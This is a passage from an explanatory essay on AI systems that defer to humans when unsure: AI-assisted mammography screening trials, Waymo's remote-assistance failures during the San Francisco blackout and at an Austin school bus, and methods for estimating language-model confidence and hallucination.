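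The researchers showed radiologists the score, hoping "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow that is 50 times as common in scans with cancer as in those without. At the rates in the table, the shadow raises the chance of cancer to about 1% for a scan with a score of 1 to 7 and to about 80% for one with a score of 10, so it makes sense to recall the woman with the score of 10 more readily. The calculation overstates the difference if the AI has already taken the shadow into account, because the shadow is then counted twice. The same double-counting misled radiologists with chest X-rays.

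### Where the 44% cut in reading comes from

If one radiologist reads every scan and a second reads a share h of them, each scan gets an average of 1 + h readings. When h is one tenth, that is 1.1 readings instead of 2, or 45% fewer. In the trial, 7.2% of the AI group's scans scored 10 and went to two readers, as did another 0.7% that the software failed to score. Both groups also had consensus meetings, at which two radiologists looked at a scan again. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures needed to reconstruct the total number of readings.

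| Readings | AI group (53,043 women) | Control group (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Second reader | 4,168 | 52,872 |
| Consensus meetings, two readings each | 4,046 | 3,916 |
| Reconstructed total | 61,257 | 109,660 |
| Reported total | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The totals differ by 48,444 readings, the 44% reduction that Hernström and colleagues report. A design of this kind cannot cut readings by more than half as long as at least one person reads every scan.

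The time saved is probably less than 44%. The trial didn't measure reading time, and most of the readings it avoided were of low-risk scans, which radiologists tend to read quickly. Extra meetings can also use up some of the time saved, though the AI group in MASAI had only 65 more.

### What the randomised trial found

The figures for cancers, recalls and false positives in the table below are from Hernström and colleagues, and the rest are from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They are usually more dangerous than cancers found at screening.

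| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Women were assigned to the groups at random, so the 29% higher detection rate (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) is good evidence that the AI-supported procedure found more cancers. However, the trial tested the procedure as a whole, including the triage, the visible scores and the marks highlighting suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more. It can't show how much each part contributed, or whether using two readers as well as the AI for every scan would have found still more cancers.

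The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a 12% reduction in diagnoses in the years after screening. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial met its main aim, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. That result is valuable because the procedure used little more than half the readings, but it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

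The higher sensitivity was calculated by counting only interval cancers as missed. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards. Randomisation should have given both groups similar numbers of cancers at the start. Unless chance explains the difference, most of the extra cancers found at screening must therefore be ones that would have been found later in the control group or would never have caused trouble. Finding either kind raises measured sensitivity, but only finding the first kind can help a patient.

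The trial took place in one Swedish region with one reading centre, one AI program and mostly experienced radiologists, who recalled few women by international standards. A screening programme with less experienced readers might not get the same results from single reading.

### Germany: showing only confident predictions

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every scan. The AI, made by Vara, displayed a prediction only when it was confident, which meant that the scan's suspicion score was very low or very high. It tagged scans with very low scores as normal. For scans with very high scores, a feature called the safety net displayed an alert and highlighted the suspicious area, but only after the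 radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious. This design avoids showing radiologists uncertain predictions like those that did harm in the chest X-ray experiment.

Before the study, Vara set the two thresholds on past German scans so that about 60% would get a normal tag and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. In the AI group, the shares were 59% and 1.5%, so coverage was about 61%. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged normal, or about 1 in 7,700. This count excludes any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

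The safety net triggered for 3,959 scans. The alert never appeared for 1,726 of them. Radiologists saw it for the other 2,233 and changed their assessment of 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one in eleven of the alerts they saw led to the diagnosis of a cancer that the radiologist using the software had initially passed over. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

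PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists chose, for each scan, whether to use the AI software. A scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used it. Radiologists could see whether a scan was tagged normal before they chose. Some read the scans tagged normal in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group.

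Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how likely each scan was to be in the AI group, given who read it and whether the AI tagged it as normal. They then gave the most weight to scans that could easily have been in either group, which changed the results substantially.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
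| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After correction, the AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher, with a confidence interval of 5.7% to 30.8%. The finding on recalls depends entirely on the correction, since the uncorrected recall rate was higher in the AI group. The researchers got similar results with several other methods. They also tested for remaining bias by repeating the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. The difference was only 0.8%, but the confidence interval was −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias remains possible. For example, a radiologist might open a scan without a normal tag, notice something worrying and switch programs. The correction could not account for that, because it used only the tag and the readers' identities.

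Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) compared the evidence by study design in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Detection was 22% higher with AI across five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and 13% higher across three randomised or paired trials, although the second estimate was too imprecise to rule out no gain. They warn that confounding (other differences between the groups) would produce this pattern. The 29% gain in MASAI makes PRAIM's result more plausible, but the two studies tested different software used in different ways. PRAIM also has no results yet for interval cancers, so its sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated as they were for MASAI.

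Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Skipping both readings of each of those scans would have cut total readings by 57%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. This is a calculation about past scans, not a trial of automation. In real use, radiologists would know that none of the scans they saw had been tagged normal, which might change how they read them.

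### Britain: a threshold that no longer fitted

Both designs depend on a score meaning the same thing in use as it did when the threshold was set. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that a score's meaning can change in practice. They first tested Google's system on past scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system detected 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%. These sensitivities are lower than those in MASAI partly because the researchers also counted cancers found up to 39 months after the scan.

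They then ran the system live at 12 London sites from November 2023 to February 2024 without letting it influence care. They had set its thresholds using scans from about 2016. After about two weeks, they checked how many women it would have recalled, then raised the thresholds.

| | First human reader | AI at the original threshold | First human reader, later period | AI at the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
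| Service 1 | 3.8% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The aim was for the AI's recall rate to exceed the first reader's by no more than two percentage points. The new threshold achieved this at one service but not at the other.

Distribution shift had made the threshold wrong, but the AI still ranked scans as well as before. Its AUROC was 0.98 on both old and new scans when the researchers counted only cancers found at that screening. One likely cause of the shift was newer X-ray equipment. In the earlier test, the AI's recall rate had been 10.9% with a newer machine and 6.3% with an older one from the same manufacturer. The mix of patients had also changed, and human readers had become more selective. Kelly and colleagues note that the score was not a perfectly calibrated probability, and suggest that a calibration step might make thresholds easier to transfer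 between sites.

The researchers used recall rates because it takes years to learn which women had cancers that screening missed. A recall rate can show that a threshold flags too many women, but not whether a new threshold misses too many cancers. The live run included only 73 cancers found at screening, which is too few to answer that question.

In a programme like Sweden's, a downward drift in scores could be harder to detect than an upward one. If scores drifted upwards, more scans would go to two readers, and staff would soon notice the extra work. A downward drift would reduce the workload but send more cancers to a single reader, and the harm might become visible only when interval cancers appeared.

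The British study also shows why counting readings can overstate the time saved. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. Initial human readings fell by 46%, but the AI and the remaining reader disagreed more often than two human readers had, so arbitration readings rose by 60%. Total reading time fell by an estimated 32%.

### Wrong suggestions and withheld ones

Experiments have found large harms when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The radiologists used BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The suggestions were correct for ten practice scans and then wrong for 12 of the next 40.

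| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This suggests strong automation bias, because the radiologists had the scan itself as evidence against the wrong suggestion. But the experiment compares only right and wrong suggestions, with no unaided readings, so it can't show how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats evidence from simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not as proof of harm in practice.

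*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes readings without AI, although it had only nine readers and 20 cases. When the AI raised a false alarm on a brain scan, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. Experience may therefore protect readers better than the mammography figures suggest, at least against false alarms.

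The error rate in the mammography experiment was also artificially high, with 30% of the AI's suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists got about 71% of the 40 ratings right overall, 11 percentage points below their accuracy when the suggestion was correct. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists responded in the same way, the gap would be less than one point. In practice they might respond worse, since people who rarely see an AI make a mistake have less reason to check it.

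Selective prediction should reduce this harm by withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. With AI, a random half of the clinicians saw all its predictions, while the other half saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so the selection was better than would be possible with any real system. The results below cover only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

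| | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the usual level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as those who saw the wrong predictions. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions for which they saw a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. This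 comparison was exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age and profession.

The absence of a prediction can be informative, and its meaning depends on the system's design. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found about 16 cancers per 1,000 scans without a normal tag, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 with one. It would be dangerous for a radiologist to find a missing tag reassuring, so training for such a system needs to cover what a missing tag means.

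### Why screening improved despite these risks

The experiments measured what happens when an AI is wrong, while the screening studies measured the combined effect of its right and wrong outputs. Wrong suggestions may have misled some radiologists in Sweden and Germany too. If so, the cancers the AI helped them find more than made up for these mistakes.

The order of work also helped. Radiologists in MASAI first read each scan without the AI's marks, although they could see its overall score. In PRAIM, the safety net appeared only after a radiologist had reached a judgment, so it could prompt a second look but not influence the first. By contrast, radiologists in the mammography experiment had a suggested answer to the question they had to decide.

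A wrong high score was also usually easy to correct. In MASAI, it led to another reading and perhaps a consensus meeting before any recall. The researchers had told radiologists to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, yet the radiologists recalled only 39% of these women. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected just over half of the safety-net alerts.

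Wrong low scores are more worrying, because a scan with a low score may get one fewer reader or a quicker look. Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with no prediction. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 scans tagged normal in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. The numbers are small (20 and 25 cancers), and different radiologists read the scans, so this is only a hint that the tag made people less careful. Such errors had little effect on the overall results because few cancers had low scores.

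### Overdiagnosis, deaths and skills

Screening sometimes finds cancers that would never have harmed the woman. This overdiagnosis leads to surgery and other treatment with no benefit. The risk is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, particularly low-grade ones. In MASAI, in situ cancers made up 23 of the 76 extra cancers found with AI. Reassuringly, none of the increase was in the lowest grade, and about half was in the highest. In PRAIM, in situ cancers accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance.

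Later screening rounds can help to distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. If AI finds cancers earlier, there should be fewer new cancers at the next round and fewer advanced cancers later. If many of the extra cancers were harmless, the total number of cancers found will stay higher. So far in MASAI, screening with AI has found more small tumours but almost the same number of invasive tumours over 20 mm, 44 compared with 48.

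Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer either. More early detection could reduce deaths, but the trial can't show whether it does. Its interval-cancer result only makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely over two years.

The long-term effect on radiologists' skills is also unknown. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies (bowel examinations) in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they started using it routinely and 22.4% afterwards. It was a before-and-after study, so other changes may have contributed. Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results could encourage overreliance. MASAI offers little evidence on this because its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so they kept practising without AI in about half of their sessions. They would lose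 that practice if a programme used AI for every scan.

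## Robotaxis that ask people for help when unsure

A driverless car may be standing in traffic while it waits for a person's answer, whereas a mammogram that an AI leaves undecided can wait for a radiologist. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses a form of selective prediction in which its cars handle most situations themselves and send questions to staff about some of the rest. Two incidents in the winter of 2025–26 show how this can fail. In one, too many cars sent questions at once, and in the other, a person gave the wrong answer.

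### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, a vehicle drives itself but can send a question to a person elsewhere, who answers without steering or braking. Aurora (2026), Waymo and five other companies described their arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. When a Waymo car sends a question, software assigns it to an available agent trained in that type of request. After answering, the agent can help another car. Questions range from whether the cabin is clean to which path to take around an obstacle.

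Agents take seconds on average to answer. According to Waymo's letter, the car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies, and can reject the advice it gets. It sometimes asks as an extra check even when it could confidently proceed.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One agent can serve about 43 cars only because agents don't watch the cars continuously and few cars need an answer at the same moment.

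### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human agent that they could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

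In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for help rose well above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars stayed at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

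According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some accounts overstate how many cars stalled. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a figure of over 1,500 robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026, but that is roughly the number of stops.

Even the number of stops is only a rough measure of the problem. It includes some stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting behind other traffic, and leaves out any shorter than two minutes. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the other 63 cases, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car, which was sometimes parked out of the way. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

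*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences for emergency services. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for more fire engines. Another car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked a fire crew on its way to a different fire, and a dispatcher who called Waymo to have the car removed was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers made 31 calls in total to Waymo's emergency hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

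City agencies identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agencies believe the true number was higher because staff had more urgent work to do than write reports. They also acknowledge that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

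The surge in requests doesn't explain everything. Firefighters found the car blocking traffic at the substation at about 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers started calling the hotline at around 3 p.m., two hours before the time Waymo gives for the surge.

Waymo apologised at the hearing. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had not paused its service sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It also reports that the power company's estimates of when electricity would return had been too optimistic. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety quoted by Fortune, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had problems.

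### When every car asks at once

A robotaxi service with plenty of operators can suddenly have too few. Suppose, for example, that 50 operators can each answer 120 questions an hour, or 6,000 in total, and the fleet makes 12,000 crossings an hour.

| Crossings at which the car asks | Questions per hour | Unanswered after one hour | Wait for a new question by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,200 | Almost none | Almost none |
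| 60% | 7,200 | 1,200 | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 10,800 | 4,800 | 48 minutes |

On an ordinary day, the operators are busy only a fifth of the time. If cars had an independent 10% chance of asking for help at each crossing, the hourly total would almost always be between 1,100 and 1,300, well below the operators' capacity of 6,000. But a blackout makes all the cars unsure for the same reason. If they ask at more than half of their crossings, the backlog grows for as long as the blackout lasts.

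In a real fleet, the backlog eventually stops growing because waiting cars make no more crossings, but by then much of the fleet is standing still. Stalled cars can also block each other, as some did in San Francisco. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Smith adds that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. The same blackout also overloaded the emergency hotline, a second bottleneck.

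Hiring enough people for the busiest hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. A company can instead limit its cars to the number its staff can support. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as having a blackout. Cars in that region then don't need to ask about dark signals at all, a Waymo product director explained at the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Because the requests have a common cause, one person's answer can serve hundreds of cars. However, this approach also removes a check on each crossing, and if staff mark the wrong region,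 every car there gets the same wrong information.

The cost of waiting also needs to enter the decision to ask. The deferral rule for chest X-rays compared how likely the machine and the person were to be right. For a car in traffic, asking is worthwhile only if

reduction in the chance of an error × harm of an error > expected wait × harm per minute of waiting

Suppose an agent's answer lowers the chance of a dangerous crossing from 0.2% to 0.1%, and a dangerous crossing is as bad as blocking a lane for 1,000 minutes. Asking is then worth a wait of up to one minute. If the queue is 12 minutes long, the car should cross by itself or, if that is too risky, get out of the way. A car that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold will join the queue no matter how long it is.

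A car's classification also depends on what it does while it waits for help. Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on the scale engineers use for automated driving, which means that it needs no human to take over and can reach a safe stop by itself. Smith argues that this label fits if a waiting car keeps moving safely or parks somewhere safe. If it stops in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, Level 3 is arguably more accurate. Aurora told Markey that if one of its driverless trucks got no reply, it would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

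### A wrong answer in Austin

In Austin, Texas, the person answered quickly enough but incorrectly. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required other traffic to stop and stay stopped.

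An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other cars passed the bus, and the Waymo car sent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and there was no crash.

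The car had been right to stop, and the human check led it to a wrong decision. Every company in Markey's inquiry had said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that this incident casts doubt on that assurance. The assurance may cover only some kinds of advice. Waymo's letter gives the example of a car that delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The car's sensors can detect a cyclist, but in Austin the agent supplied a fact that the car had been unsure about. If the road ahead looked clear, the car may have had no reason to reject the agent's answer.

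One safeguard would be to treat a person's answer as evidence instead of as a final decision. Suppose a car puts the chance that a bus's signals are active at 90%, and agents give the right answer to this question 98% of the time, independently of the car's own errors. By Bayes' rule, a "No" changes the odds from 9 to 1 to

9 × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.18

This is a probability of about 16%. If illegally passing the bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the chance that the signals are active is above 1/101, or about 1%. It should therefore wait despite the first "No". A second independent "No" would lower the chance to about 0.4%, and the car could go. But two agents looking at the same unclear picture would not be independent, so the second answer would lower the chance by less.

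The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No". Markey's report suggests that the agent may have had no US driving licence or may have seen outdated information because of a slow connection. Neither seems likely. The agents without US licences are overseas, according to the report, and this one was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second would have mattered little because the car and the bus were stationary.

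Some other school bus incidents had a different cause. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update. In some circumstances, a car that had stopped for a school bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

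On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The regulator is still examining the causes, so it is unclear how many of the later incidents involved a wrong answer from a person. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. The NTSB has not yet issued its final report. In Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses*, an agency spokesperson expected the report one to two years after the investigation began in January 2026.

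### What companies told Senator Markey

Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 and published the findings on 31 March. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help from remote staff. Waymo called these figures trade secrets and said that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its cars' performance, because the cars resolve most of them without an answer. It added that requests per mile had fallen over time. May Mobility said that companies measure such rates differently, so comparing them could be misleading.

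These are reasonable objections to ranking companies by a single number, but they don't justify withholding all information about workload. An average rate would not have revealed the risk in San Francisco. A regulator would also need to know how many requests could arrive in the worst hour, how many the staff could answer, and what the cars would do while they waited.

The report also compares latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote staff. The table gives the one-way figures, with a dash where the report has none.

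| Company | Typical latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 to staff, 80 to vehicle | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

Research cited in Markey's report suggests that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but according to the report, nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Latency matters more in remote driving because someone steering a moving car needs an up-to-date picture at every moment, while an agent answering a question usually takes seconds anyway. It is therefore a greater concern for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but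 as of February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey considers this an unnecessary risk because road rules differ between countries. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in US road rules, monitors their work closely, and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. Neither side offered evidence on whether the overseas agents make more mistakes, which would be more informative than where they were licensed.

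Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and announced plans for legislation. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) says the bill will set standards for latency and for the location and qualifications of remote staff, and will require companies to report on their use of remote assistance.

### The crash record

By Waymo's own figures, its overall safety record is much better than these incidents might suggest. In its letter to Markey, the company reported that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. At the San Francisco hearing, it put the reduction in that city at 88%, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

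Human drivers also make the mistakes for which Waymo is under investigation. Five of the six vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin were not Waymo's, and the NTSB describes only the Waymo car as having stopped before passing.

Crash figures don't cover every failure, though. The Austin incident caused no crash, and a car can delay an ambulance for 40 minutes without touching another vehicle. As the fleet grows, one blackout can also stop more cars at once, even if the crash rate per mile stays the same. San Francisco has therefore asked California's regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and to make companies disclose how often, where and for how long their cars stop. Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking.

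## How language models express confidence and when they decline to answer

A Waymo car that is unsure what to do can send a question to a person. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can reply "I don't know", but it often gives a fluent wrong answer instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

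Language models sometimes write plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. These would do less harm if every answer came with a reliable probability of being correct. Language models do calculate a probability for every word they write, but it measures how likely that word is to follow the preceding text, not whether the answer is correct.

### Why the probability of the next word is not enough

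A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token it could add, then draws one. These probabilities describe how the text is likely to continue, which can differ from what is true.

A language model can give a high probability to an answer but a low probability to each way of wording it. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give 40% to "Canberra", 35% to "It's Canberra", 15% to "The capital is Canberra" and 10% to "Sydney". The three replies that name Canberra total 90%, though none has more than 40%. Length also lowers a reply's probability. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 90%, the whole sentence has a probability of about 35%, whether it is true or false.

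A false answer can also have a high probability. If many people write that Sydney is Australia's capital, "Sydney" is a likely continuation. Once the model has written "The capital of Australia is Syd", the next token is almost certain to be "ney", but that probability reflects spelling and isn't evidence that Sydney is the capital.

### Ways to estimate whether an answer is right

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to offer it a list of answers labelled A to D and read the probability of each letter. This removes differences in wording and takes a single pass through the model. But someone has to list the possible answers, and the letters' probabilities add up to 100% even when none of the options is right. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench* that users of commercial models often have no access to these probabilities. A model that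 writes out its reasoning first has also usually settled on an answer before it reaches the letter, so the letter's probability can be close to 100% whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, describes two ways researchers can turn an open question into one with two options. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "correct" when shown a question and its own earlier answer. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", comes from asking the model whether it knows the answer before it gives one. Neither is a calibrated probability until someone adjusts it using questions with known answers.

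Asking the model to give its confidence as a number, such as 85%, works with any model and uses only a few extra tokens. But the number is generated text, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that it may partly reflect the wording of the request instead of the model's uncertainty. Models also give a few values more often than others, as GPT-5.2 did with 90, 95 and 100 on MMLU.

Repeated answers can reveal uncertainty without any question about confidence. A researcher asks the same thing ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and a second model groups the replies by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer. If seven replies mean Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne, the confidence in Canberra is 70%. Semantic entropy summarises the spread across the groups, where p is each group's share of the replies:

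semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

The entropy of these ten replies is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The method takes about ten times as much computing as a single answer, plus the work of grouping the replies.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats contradictory replies as a sign that a model has no stable answer, which is consistent with the example of the three birthdays. Agreement between replies is weaker evidence that an answer is right. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, but the correct number is 1. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. Replies can also differ without any of them being wrong, for example when a user asks the model to name a French river.

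A trained probe can take much less computation to run. It is a small classifier that learns which patterns in the numbers a language model computes as it processes text accompany wrong answers. Building one requires access to the model's internals and many answers already marked right or wrong, and the probe may fail on questions unlike those used to train it.

Another option is a separate scorer, a model that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question without writing any text. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) presents one from the company Fastino Labs. On a public leaderboard's hidden questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.0%, against 4.1–8.0% for five rival scorers, and it typically took less than a tenth of a second. The developers trained it to treat "I don't know" as an ordinary option on questions of knowledge. Like the lettered list, it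 needs the possible answers in advance.

### How training affects calibration

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers grade its predictions with the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so pretraining favours probabilities that match how often each token follows the preceding text. On a multiple-choice question the next token is the answer's letter, and by 2022 researchers had found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on such questions.

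*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that a calibrated pretrained model can be expected to produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. If the model has never seen someone's birthday, a calibrated forecast gives each date a chance of about 1 in 365, so if the model writes a date, it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. The share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many others are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

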